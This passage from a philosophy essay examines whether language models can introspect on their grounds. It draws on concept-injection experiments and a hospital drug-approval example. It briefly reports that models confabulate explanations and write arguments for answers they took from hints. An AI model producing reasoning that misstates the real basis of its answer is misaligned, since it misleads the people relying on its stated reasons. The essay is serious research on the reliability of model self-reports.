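Injecting a vector for the forced word worked better than injecting one for an unrelated word, and injecting the vector after the forced answer had no similar effect. The text of the conversation was the same each time, so the model apparently drew on what it had computed before the word appeared to decide whether the word was its own. Like Inga after a surgeon has altered her memory, it consulted the right sort of record but found something false in it. The best layer for this test was just over halfway up the model, rather than two thirds, which Lindsey takes as a sign that models have several separate mechanisms for such tasks.

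This test comes closer than the first to addressing the question of basis, because the model reports whether a word came from its own earlier state. But an internalist would also want to know why that state represented bread, and the model confabulated an explanation for that.

### How the usual "no" gives way

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Google's Gemma3-27B produces these reports. It tests 500 concepts and uses features much like those in the addition study.

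The researchers found two groups of features that affect whether the model reports an injected concept. "Evidence carriers", in the layers soon after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to something more general, such as interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes very little. "Gates", in later layers, push the model towards answering "no" when asked if it notices an injected concept. They are most active when there is no injection. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and once the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

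Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they returned the leading gates to their normal activity on injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed values on trials without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Holding the evidence carriers at their normal level roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

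The mechanism is also more complicated than a general push towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected both the result and its exact opposite, one at a time. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs, which could not happen if vectors triggered detection by pointing in a single "yes" direction.

A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't have this ability. Before any further training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought on 42.3% of control trials, about as often as on injection trials. Macar and colleagues looked for when the ability appears by testing OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of its training. It was still absent after the model learned to imitate good replies, but appeared after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, in which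 a model learns to favour the better of two replies. False alarms then fell to almost zero, while the model still detected a moderate number of injections.

Macar and colleagues repeated this stage under different conditions. The model's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points after ordinary preference training, but by only 0.6 points when they shuffled the preferences. No particular subject in the training data was necessary for the model to detect injections. Nobody had trained it to do so, and the researchers don't know why learning preferences between replies produces this ability. Part of the explanation may be that a "yes" carries no information until the model has learned to say "no" when nothing has been injected.

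Models also learn in training to deny having thoughts or internal states, which hides some of their ability to notice an inserted concept. A low detection rate may therefore understate how often a model has registered the concept.

### What an informative prompt changes

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, the injection continued while the model replied. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected the vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from Alibaba, processed the first exchange of a conversation, and then asked the model about the injection. They had fixed the model's reply in that exchange beforehand, so its words contained no clue. The model could detect the injection only through the values that attention carries forward from earlier positions.

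When the prompt contained only the question, the probability that the model would answer "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and summarising Lindsey's results. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Both kinds of trial used the same document, so the model couldn't have learned from it whether a concept had been injected, just as a reworded question about a stored fact doesn't supply the answer.

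It is less clear that the information in the document helped the model. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, meaningless filler text of the same length gave the highest accuracy, 84%, where chance is 50%. When they wrongly told the model that they had retrained its weights, it did about as well as with the accurate prompt. The informative document lowered the accuracy of another model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance.

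Much of the signal never reached the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the vectors from earlier layers into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, but it dropped sharply in the last few layers. As with the probe that ranked Volvo Buses above BMW, researchers were reading the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that the model itself had access to the information.

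### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, can notice an injected thought without having any idea what it is about. They injected 821 concepts into the models at many layers and strengths. At the most favourable layer, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9% of injections, but it never named more than 13.9% correctly at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect more wrong guesses related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

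Naming a concept also depends on different conditions from noticing it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen replied, it noticed about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially for injections in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. In another test, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, which raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

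Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models first detect that something is odd and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people make up explanations for their choices. If the injection continues while the model guesses, it sometimes pushes the model towards the right answer. Macar and colleagues likewise found that in Gemma, noticing an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms.

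The "apple" answers don't entirely rule out access to content, because a strong habit of saying "apple" could override a weak signal about bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model a numbered list of nine concepts to choose from, which makes this habit less of a problem. Using the probabilities near the top of the model's stack of layers, they recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, out of the log₂ 9 (about 3.17) bits that perfect identification would give. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time in this test but never identified "cats" or "bread".

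Lederman and Mahowald reply that such results show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Because they shuffled the list and asked the model for a number, a simple tendency to write the concept's name can't explain the result. But the model could still have matched a lingering pattern to an item on the list without registering that anyone had put the pattern there.

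### Strange prompts and a bias towards "yes"

Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. In Lindsey's design, something unusual happens only on the injection trials, so a model could succeed by detecting strangeness of any kind. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials on which only the prompt was strange. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had detected real injections with very few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also reported injections on the trials with strange prompts. When given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

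Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, so they don't conclude that the models lack introspection. A woman may know that she is anxious and be wrong about whether coffee or bad news is the cause. But if models can't tell where their states came from, a "yes" is poor evidence that they have detected an intervention in their activations specifically. It also doesn't show that they meet Singh's second condition for introspection, representing their own representations.

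A simpler explanation is that injections make models more likely to say yes. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the apparent detections by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and *Introspection or entropy?* raises a similar doubt about other open models. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this bias with plain factual questions, but more with questions that resembled the original one. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and said in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that someone had injected a thought into a different model as into itself.

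In a discussion of *Introspection or entropy?*, the *Latent Introspection* team replied that the paper's experiments kept the injection running while the model answered, whereas their own did not. In their controls, injections hardly changed answers to obvious questions, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect on reported detections. But injections changed answers to some questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The model's uncertainty may therefore explain part of the effect, at least with some prompts.

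Attempts to repeat the original experiment have also produced conflicting results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success when the model had to both notice and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald inserted concepts at more layers and strengths in the same model, and it named up to 12.9% of them correctly.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats the main experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the appearance of introspection and generally weaken the case for it. He considers the question open, partly because outsiders can't run these tests on the most promising models. But since similar effects in open models have less impressive explanations, he thinks researchers at the leading companies now have to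 show that their models are different.

That seems a fair way to assign the burden of proof. The circuit in Gemma is the best evidence that detection is more than a bias towards "yes", but it doesn't answer the other objections. In that circuit, many small disturbances add up to switch off a default "no", which is about what one would expect if models can detect that something is odd without knowing what it is or where it came from.

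### Trained detection

Training can make detection much more reliable. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations throughout. This raised the detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it has already registered. They also describe work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, whose trained models detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and correctly named 71.2% of concepts left out of training.

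This shows that the skill transfers from some injected concepts to others. An internalist would want it to transfer to states that nobody has injected, but there is little evidence that it does. Macar and colleagues caution that better reports of injections may not mean better reports of other internal states, and the skill that Tang and colleagues trained didn't transfer even to new layers.

### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

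Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model says "yes" on 20% of these and never on the others. A "yes" then proves that there was an injection. After a "no", the probability is

P(injection | "no") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

A "no" only slightly lowers the probability that a concept was injected, which was 50% before the model answered. The table shows the same calculation for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The calculation for Opus 4.1 counts every unsuccessful reply as a "no", although some were incoherent or named the wrong concept.

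| Model and prompt | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | Chance of injection after "yes" | Chance of injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | 20% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| Qwen, bare question | 0.3% | 0.2% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen, informative document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% | 38% |

The 100% is too high, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still get through 100 control trials without an error about 5% of the time. With that false-alarm rate, the chance of an injection after a "yes" would be 87%. If only one trial in a thousand contained an injection, that chance would be less than 1%, so even a low false-alarm rate would matter a great deal outside the laboratory.

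These figures are loosely analogous to Smithies's two accessibility conditions. Under positive accessibility, one has justification if and only if one has justification to believe that one has it. The analogous condition here is that a concept has been injected if and only if the model has good grounds for thinking so. A trustworthy "yes" satisfies one direction, since the model has such grounds only when there is a concept. The other direction fails on four trials out of five, when there is a concept but the model has no grounds for thinking so.

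If the analogue of negative accessibility held, a model without an injected concept would have good reason to think there is none. Opus 4.1 correctly says "no" on control trials, but it also says "no" on so many injection trials that its answer gives it little reason to believe that no concept was injected.

The analogy is loose because an injected concept doesn't justify anything, and because Smithies's conditions don't depend on what a thinker can report. But the comparison separates Opus 4.1's "yes" answers, which are strong evidence of an injection, from its "no" answers, which are very weak evidence that there wasn't one. Overall accuracy hides this difference. If half the trials contain an injection, Opus 4.1 is right on 60% of all trials, which is only slightly better than guessing.

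### Evidence that fits the conversation

Access internalists hold that a believer must be able to access the content of her evidence, so detecting an anomaly is not enough. Turri's juror Miss Knowit can defend her verdict by citing the fingerprints, but she could not defend it if all she could say was that something in her mind was relevant to the case.

For this purpose, naming a concept matters more than noticing it. Macar and colleagues concentrate on noticing because they find it unsurprising that a model can name a concept added to its activations. Lindsey's fourth criterion likewise excludes a concept that the model simply outputs as a word. But Alston doesn't require a believer to represent her grounds as thoughts first. Suppose a pattern for the fingerprints leads a model to a guilty verdict, and the same pattern leads it to mention the fingerprints when asked for its reason. That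 might be all the access Alston requires, even if the model has no general ability to monitor its own states.

Some of Lindsey's results suggest that models can report content in this way. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models repeated the sentence exactly and named a word related to the concept at rates well above chance. They could therefore report the concept without confusing it with the text, although the Opus models did substantially worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

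An injected concept differs from ordinary evidence because the experimenter chose it to be out of place. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say "it stands to reason" that models able to detect injected concepts can also access their naturally occurring activations. But this doesn't follow if the models detect injections as anomalies. When a user asks for the capital of France, the question should produce activations for France and Paris. A mechanism that responds to disturbances would miss these activations because they aren't disturbances, even though the answer depends on them.

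The test with forced words is more relevant to ordinary conditions, because a model can compare any word with what it was about to say. Lindsey also suggests injecting whole propositions or preferences. An internalist could learn more from injections that strengthened one of several reasons already in the prompt, such as the fingerprints in a trial that also had eyewitnesses. If the model's verdict and its stated reason both changed with the injection, that would be evidence that the model could access the basis of its answer without having to notice anything out of place.

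Detecting an anomaly can still affect what a model is justified in believing. A woman who realises that a drug is affecting her has a reason to trust her impressions less, even if she doesn't know which drug it is. A model that detects a disturbance likewise has a reason to doubt its next answer, whether the disturbance came from an injection or a strange prompt. But if the model took not detecting a disturbance as a sign that nothing was wrong, it would keep trusting its answers after most injections, because it fails to detect most of them.

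## What partial access would mean for access internalism

Suppose language models have partial access to their grounds. They report some of what shapes their answers and miss the rest, they sometimes report things that aren't there, and rewording a question can change what they can report. An access internalist then has to decide how much of what a model stores counts as its evidence.

The decision matters most when a stored fact would reverse a verdict. Imagine that a hospital asks a model whether to approve a drug for a patient. Approving scores 10 if the drug is safe and −100 if it harms the patient, and refusing scores 0. If p is the probability of harm, the expected value of approving is

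V = 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

Approving is better than refusing as long as p is below about 9%. Based on the patient's record alone, which is in the model's context, p is 1% and V is 8.9. But the model's weights also hold a warning that the drug is dangerous when combined with another medicine the patient takes. Including the warning raises p to 20% and lowers V to −12. The model recalls the warning only on some attempts.

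### Counting only what the model can reach

On a strict version of access internalism, evidence includes only what the model can bring up at the time. That would be most of its context and the few stored facts it can easily recall. If the warning doesn't surface, the model's evidence supports approving, with an expected value of 8.9.

A good argument for this version is that nobody can adjust her beliefs to evidence she can't reach. If a doctor asks the model to defend its approval, it can cite only the record. Telling it to consider everything it has stored won't help if it doesn't retrieve the warning.

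However, if two models store the same warning and only one recalls it, the strict version implies that the forgetful one is justified in approving the drug and the other isn't, so poor recall becomes an advantage. A defender can say that the forgetful model reasons well from poor information and that the fault lies in its recall. That seems right if the model could never have found the warning, but less so if it only had to think for another minute. The strict version also has trouble with ordinary stored beliefs, such as a belief about an address that Goldman's cook isn't thinking about.

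### Counting what a question would bring out

On a dispositional version, a subject has access to whatever suitable questioning would bring out. The cook therefore has access to her address, because she would give it if anyone asked. But it is hard to say which questions are suitable.

Suppose the model recalls the warning on 30% of attempts when the hospital asks whether the drug is safe for this patient, and on 90% when it asks whether the drug could interact with anything the patient already takes. Neither question supplies the warning, as a question that described the interaction and asked the model to confirm it would. If a fact has to surface on at least half of all attempts to count as evidence, the model has the warning as evidence only under the second wording.

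An internalist could choose the suitable questions in advance. Competent doctors check for interactions before they approve a drug, so a question about interactions is arguably suitable whatever the hospital asked. The model would then have the warning as evidence in both cases and should refuse. But this standard comes from medical practice, not from the model's own point of view. Two models with identical weights and contexts could have different evidence because only one worked in a profession whose members had learned to ask about interactions, and an internalist can hardly accept that. The standard would stay internal if the suitable questions were those the model would generate for itself, although these also depend on the prompt.

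### Weighting evidence by how easily it surfaces

A graded version avoids the cutoff by letting evidence count in proportion to its accessibility. Recall does come in degrees, and it would be odd if a fact that surfaces on 51% of attempts counted fully while one that surfaces on 49% counted for nothing. The obvious way to apply the idea is to average the two expected values. If q is the chance that the warning surfaces,

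V(q) = (1 − q) × 8.9 + q × (−12) = 8.9 − 20.9q.

When the hospital asks whether the drug is safe, q is 0.3 and the average is 2.63, so the model should approve. When it asks about interactions, q is 0.9 and the average is −9.91, so the model should refuse. The correct decision changes from approval to refusal at about q = 0.43, even though the patient, the drug and the model's weights stay the same.

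The average treats the chance of recalling a warning as if it were the chance that the warning applies. Suppose a doctor knew about the interaction but thought there was only a 30% chance that the patient took the second medicine. She should put the probability of harm at 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%, which gives an expected value of exactly 2.63. But the information the model can use supports 20% when the warning surfaces and 1% when it doesn't, so it doesn't support 6.7% on any attempt.

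The average also fails to predict how well the model will do. Suppose the model approves whenever the warning doesn't surface. Under the first wording it approves on 70% of attempts, and each approval is worth −12 once the warning is taken into account, so its average result is −8.4, not the predicted 2.63. Under the second wording its average result is −1.2, not −9.91. The average does predict the model's own estimate, over many attempts, of how good approving would be. An engineer might want to know that, though it is a fact about the model rather than the drug.

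A defender of grading could instead say that accessibility determines how firmly the model possesses evidence, but not what that evidence supports. The model would then weakly possess a strong reason to refuse. This view is coherent, but it no longer determines whether the model should approve the drug.

### Justification as an ideal

Smithies's conditions don't depend on whether the warning surfaces, because he denies that a thinker's psychological limits restrict what she has justification to believe. He quotes David Christensen's remark that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". In *Why Justification Matters*, he compares epistemic ideals with ideals in chess, which may also be beyond human ability. An account of the best move can be correct even if players blunder.

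The ideal is very demanding. Smithies holds that everyone has justification to believe all the truths of logic and mathematics, though few people can use it. Suppose the patient's record gives her weight, the dose and the safe limit per kilogram, and that multiplying the limit by her weight would show that the dose is too high. On the strict version, the overdose isn't part of the model's evidence until it has done the multiplication. On Smithies's view, the model has justification to believe that the dose is too high as soon as it has the record, which seems the better verdict.

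The warning is different because nobody could deduce it from the record. Smithies says that ideal reflection works on a thinker's actual state of information and doesn't add to it. The model should refuse if that state includes the warning and approve if it doesn't. We can't tell whether the state includes the warning from the idea of ideal reflection alone, so we also need a theory of what evidence is.

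Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, objects that Smithies isn't talking about reflection at all. Physicists who study a ball rolling down a slope can ignore friction, which is usually a small disturbance, but if they ignored gravity, they would lose the thing they wanted to explain. Kornblith thinks Smithies leaves out something just as essential, since he sets aside not only distraction and fatigue but also the processes by which people reflect. Kornblith also imagines a world in which no creature capable of reflection ever evolved. Smithies would still allow justified beliefs there, and would explain them by a process that had never taken place.

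The same complaint suggests that the theory can't be tested on machines. If a model fails to report its grounds, Smithies can always attribute the failure to the model's limited capacities. He admits that his account is circular, since it defines ideal reflection in terms of justification, but says that it is "not trivial". It commits him to the claim that beliefs are justified if a thinker brings them into line with her justified views about her own justification. That claim is philosophical, though, and measuring a model's reports wouldn't test it.

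This means that the theory can't predict how any model will behave, but it isn't a serious fault in a theory of an ideal. People's probability judgements are often incoherent, and nobody takes that to refute the laws of probability. Smithies suggests that when people ordinarily call a belief justified, they mean that it comes close enough to the ideal, given the human limits that matter in the context. Researchers could measure how close a model comes, once they had decided whether to judge it by human limits or by its own.

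### If only conscious states count

Smithies's theory of evidence has drastic consequences for models. Byrne (2021), in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, calls it "phenomenal mentalism". On this theory, a thinker's conscious experiences and consciously accessible beliefs together justify her beliefs. Smithies identifies the accessible beliefs by how they are disposed to show up in consciousness. He thinks only states tied to consciousness in this way could always be open to introspection.

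A model without consciousness would have no states of either kind. Its evidence would not support approving or refusing, and neither the record in its context nor the warning in its weights would give it any justification. A user could still have excellent reasons to trust its verdict, just as people trust a thermometer that has no reasons of its own.

If a model were conscious, its stored warning would count as long as the model was disposed to judge consciously that the combination was dangerous. Smithies would then have to say which circumstances should trigger the judgement, much as a defender of the dispositional version has to say which questions are suitable.

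Experiments on self-report could therefore settle little about a model's justification without a separate test of consciousness. Zakharova describes the main obstacle to such a test, which philosophers call the gaming problem. A model trained on what people write about their experiences could produce convincing descriptions of conscious states without having any.

### Counting stored mental states

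A mentalist can say that the model has the warning as evidence under both wordings, as long as the stored warning is one of its mental states. On this view, the model should refuse in both cases, because its weights and context are the same. This stability is the view's main attraction, because it is hard to believe that a hospital could change what a model has reason to believe about a drug by rephrasing its request.

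Byrne gives an example of evidence that someone can't retrieve. A student knows that Smithies's first name is Declan but can't recall it when she meets him. She also believes his name begins with D, because a prankster told her that his department only hires people whose names begin with D. Byrne says her evidence supports this belief, but the belief is unjustified because she holds it for a bad reason. Similarly, if the model refused the drug because its name sounded sinister, its stored warning would support the refusal but would not be the basis for it.

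He also separates evidence from the facts that make something evidence. When a woman knows that a drug is dangerous, its danger is part of her evidence because she knows of it, but she needn't have noticed that she knows. A model could likewise have the warning as evidence without being able to find it in its weights or tell that it is there.

But a mentalist has to explain what makes a stored warning a mental state. Retention in the weights isn't enough, because the weights may also retain outdated articles that call the combination safe, and the model's evidence would then include a great deal of conflicting material that it never uses. Many philosophers identify beliefs by what they do, such as guiding decisions and combining with other beliefs. A warning that surfaces on 90% of attempts does this fairly well, while one that never surfaces doesn't do it at all. A mentalist who accepts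 this standard counts the warning as evidence only to the extent that the model can use it, which is close to the dispositional version.

Byrne points out that people also use evidence to build knowledge together, as when a detective shares what she knows with a medical examiner. He uses this to argue that only known facts are evidence, but it also gives some support to an access requirement, because a doctor who relies on a model can't use a warning that the model can't produce.

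### Reliability without reflection

Externalists reject the access requirement, and Kornblith thinks the psychology of reflection gives them good reason to. Philosophers tend to treat unreflective beliefs as suspect until someone has checked them, and beliefs that survive reflection as sound until someone finds a fault. Kornblith considers both assumptions unfounded. He argues that people are especially bad at detecting their own errors when they reflect on their beliefs, and that reflection sometimes only seems to affect what they believe. It can also "form a protective bubble" around a bad belief. Kornblith holds that people reflect to get at the truth, so we should judge reflection by measuring how well it does this.

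The behaviour of models gives some support to both sides of his assessment. When they reason before answering, they recover many stored facts that they otherwise miss. But they also write arguments for answers they took from a hint. If the hospital asked the model to reconsider its approval, the model might recall the warning or produce a longer defence of its mistake.

Externalism doesn't automatically favour refusing the drug. A reliabilist asks how often a method leads to true beliefs, and the answer depends on how she describes the method. A model that judges a drug safe whenever the record suggests a 1% risk will usually be right, but one that does so when it has stored a warning about the drug will be wrong much more often. The answer is simpler for an externalist who accepts Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is everything she knows. If the model knows that the combination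 is dangerous, that fact is part of its evidence, and it should refuse.

Externalism has problems of its own. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, says that externalists have struggled to explain why the victim of a deceiving demon seems as justified in her beliefs as someone with the same experiences in a normal world. *Elusive Externalism* discusses another problem. If people don't always have access to what they should believe, it is hard to explain why a rational person can't believe something like "the drug is safe, but I shouldn't believe that it is". It proposes that access internalism is false but that its counterexamples are "elusive", so that rational people can't suspect that they are counterexamples themselves. This is harder to maintain for a model that has read about recall failures in models like itself, because it has good reason to suspect that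 it stores relevant information it hasn't recalled.

### The woman who slowly warms up

Williamson has also argued that almost nothing is always open to reflection, even for people. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that she is, and he argues that only trivial conditions, such as those that never obtain, are luminous.

Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out his argument as follows. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing and warms up so gradually that by noon she feels hot. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold, so that if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Divide the morning into milliseconds, and let Cᵢ mean that she feels cold at moment i and KCᵢ that she knows it. If feeling cold is luminous, then

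Cᵢ → KCᵢ.

Williamson adds that knowledge needs a margin for error. If she knows that she feels cold at one moment, she must still feel cold a millisecond later:

KCᵢ → Cᵢ₊₁.

Together, these assumptions imply that if she feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold at the next. She feels cold at dawn, so she feels cold one millisecond later, and so on until noon. But at noon she feels hot. One of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson concludes that feeling cold isn't luminous.

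The argument depends on the margin for error, which Srinivasan defends with a safety requirement that a person knows something only if she couldn't easily have believed it falsely. Suppose a man looks out and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has covered the window with a screen that shows rain. He doesn't know that it's raining, because he would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. Srinivasan also assumes that people are disposed to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles, for example, is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So at the last moment when the woman feels cold, there is a nearly identical situation where she doesn't feel cold but is disposed to believe that she does. Her belief that she feels cold is true, but it isn't knowledge because it isn't safe.

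A critic might reply that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold could be so closely connected that they always stop together. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, argues that Williamson's conclusion follows only if the feeling and the belief could diverge radically even under ideal reflection, which defenders of luminosity would deny. Srinivasan answers that confidence still fades gradually. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the right moment, she is almost as confident a millisecond later, when it is false. Srinivasan thinks misplaced confidence so soon afterwards is enough to prevent knowledge.

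She allows that a creature whose confidence jumped at exactly the right point could have luminous states. She thinks it very implausible that people are like this, but an engineer could easily write a program that sets a flag when a value crosses a threshold. Language models don't usually work this way. Suppose an experimenter weakened an injected concept in tiny steps until nothing was left. At the faintest step, the model would be about as likely to report an injection as with no injection at all. If it correctly said "yes" then, it would probably be right by luck.

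Williamson's argument therefore seems to apply to models, but it explains very little of their introspective failure. It shows that access fails close to a boundary, where the woman barely feels cold. The experiments found much larger failures, since even Lindsey's best models missed most of the concepts he injected. Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, argues that someone who accepts Williamson's conclusion can still hold that people are mostly or even always right about their own mental states, but it would be hard to say the same of current models.

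Smithies accepts for the sake of argument that Williamson is right about what people can know. In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, he replies that the argument doesn't affect what they have justification to believe. Suppose a woman sees a particular shade, red-48, but can't reliably tell it from red-47. According to Smithies, her experience gives her justification to believe that she is experiencing red-48. She can't use this justification to form a justified belief, because she would believe the same thing if the shade were red-47. She responds to both shades in the same way, even though they give her different evidence. On his view, a margin for error applies only to what she can know or justifiably believe.

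This reply protects his theory from Williamson's objection, but it makes justification less connected to anything a thinker can do with it. The woman can justify her belief about the shade only with help that reflection doesn't give her, such as a colour chart. Kornblith would say this isn't access in any ordinary sense.

### Whether there is anyone to reflect

Zakharova raises a more basic objection, that a model lacks the lasting subject that introspection requires. Introspection takes time, so the same subject must exist throughout. In a conversation with a model, each step is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre. According to Zakharova, the steps are connected only by a written record of the conversation, which the software adds to each new prompt. On Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, a person continues through memories, lasting beliefs and desires, and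 other psychological links with the right kind of cause. Zakharova thinks a written record is not enough. A fictional character's diary may sound introspective without describing anyone's mind.

If she is right, nobody both recalls the warning and decides about the drug. The model may write the warning in its reasoning and reach its verdict several hundred tokens later, after many separate rounds of processing. The later rounds would be like a doctor who starts her shift by reading a colleague's notes.

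But a colleague's notes can justify a doctor's belief. Most theories of justification concern what someone has reason to believe at a given time, so they don't obviously require a subject that lasts. Zakharova concedes that a subject that exists only for a single pass through the layers could conceivably introspect. Such a subject could have the warning as evidence, although it would have read the warning rather than remembered it.

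Attention also links the steps, by carrying values forward alongside the written record. In the *Latent Introspection* experiment, a model used these values to detect an injection that had left no trace in the text. In ordinary use, however, the text and the weights together determine the values, so a sceptic can still call them a by-product of the record.

Even if a lasting subject isn't necessary, Zakharova thinks models can make a mistake that introspection rules out. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a person who feels hunger can't wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" In Comșa and Shanahan's example, Gemini judged its temperature from a sentence about elephants, and it could sensibly have wondered whether another system had written that sentence.

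This objection works well against reports that rely on text, but it should be weaker against reports that draw on activations, since no other system has the same information. However, Qwen3-235B often reported injections into a different model as readily as injections into itself, so even when a report has an internal cause, it may be unclear which model's state it describes.

### Whether the model should ask itself again

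Suppose the warning hasn't surfaced, but the model knows that its recall is unreliable and thinks there is a 4% chance that it has stored a warning about this combination. It could put another question to itself before answering. If the question brings out a stored warning with probability q and never produces a false one, it has a 0.04 × q chance of turning an approval worth −12 into a refusal worth 0. On average, asking is therefore worth

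0.04 × q × 12 = 0.48q.

The question about safety is worth about 0.14 and the question about interactions about 0.43, on the same scale as the treatment scores. If asking subtracts 0.05 from the score, the model should ask either question when it is the only one available, and preferably the one about interactions when it can choose. In this calculation, the wording affects how useful a question is, which makes much better sense than letting it determine what the evidence supports.

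It is less clear that failing to ask would make the model's belief unjustified. BonJour holds that part of a person's epistemic duty is "to reflect critically upon one's beliefs", and he faults Norman the clairvoyant for neglecting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a requirement to gather evidence among the objections to evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence a person has. An evidentialist can reply that the model is justified in believing that the drug is probably safe, because the evidence it can access supports this, but is wrong to approve the drug without asking. This seems the best account of the case, because the reason to ask depends largely on how bad a mistake would be. If the loss from a mistake were 1 instead of 100, the model would have the same evidence about the drug, but the question wouldn't be worth asking.

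A duty to ask also requires someone who can have duties. Smithies holds that people can be responsible for their beliefs only if they can reflect on them critically, and he treats this responsibility as the mark of a person. If models aren't persons in this sense, the duty falls on the developers and the hospital, who could add a question about interactions to every request. Even a thinker who has the duty may be unable to tell when she is neglecting it. *The Fragile Estate* (Srinivasan, 2013) argues that people's ability to know they are violating such norms depends partly on forces outside their control. A model that underestimated how often it forgets warnings would not detect the need to ask.

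The duty would have a limit. If the model asks about interactions and recalls nothing, the chance that it has stored a warning falls from 4% to about 0.4%. Assuming that its attempts are independent, the expected benefit of asking again is about 0.045, less than the 0.05 lost by asking, so it should stop. But in this case the warning is in its weights, and on one attempt in ten the model would ask the right question, recall nothing and approve the drug.
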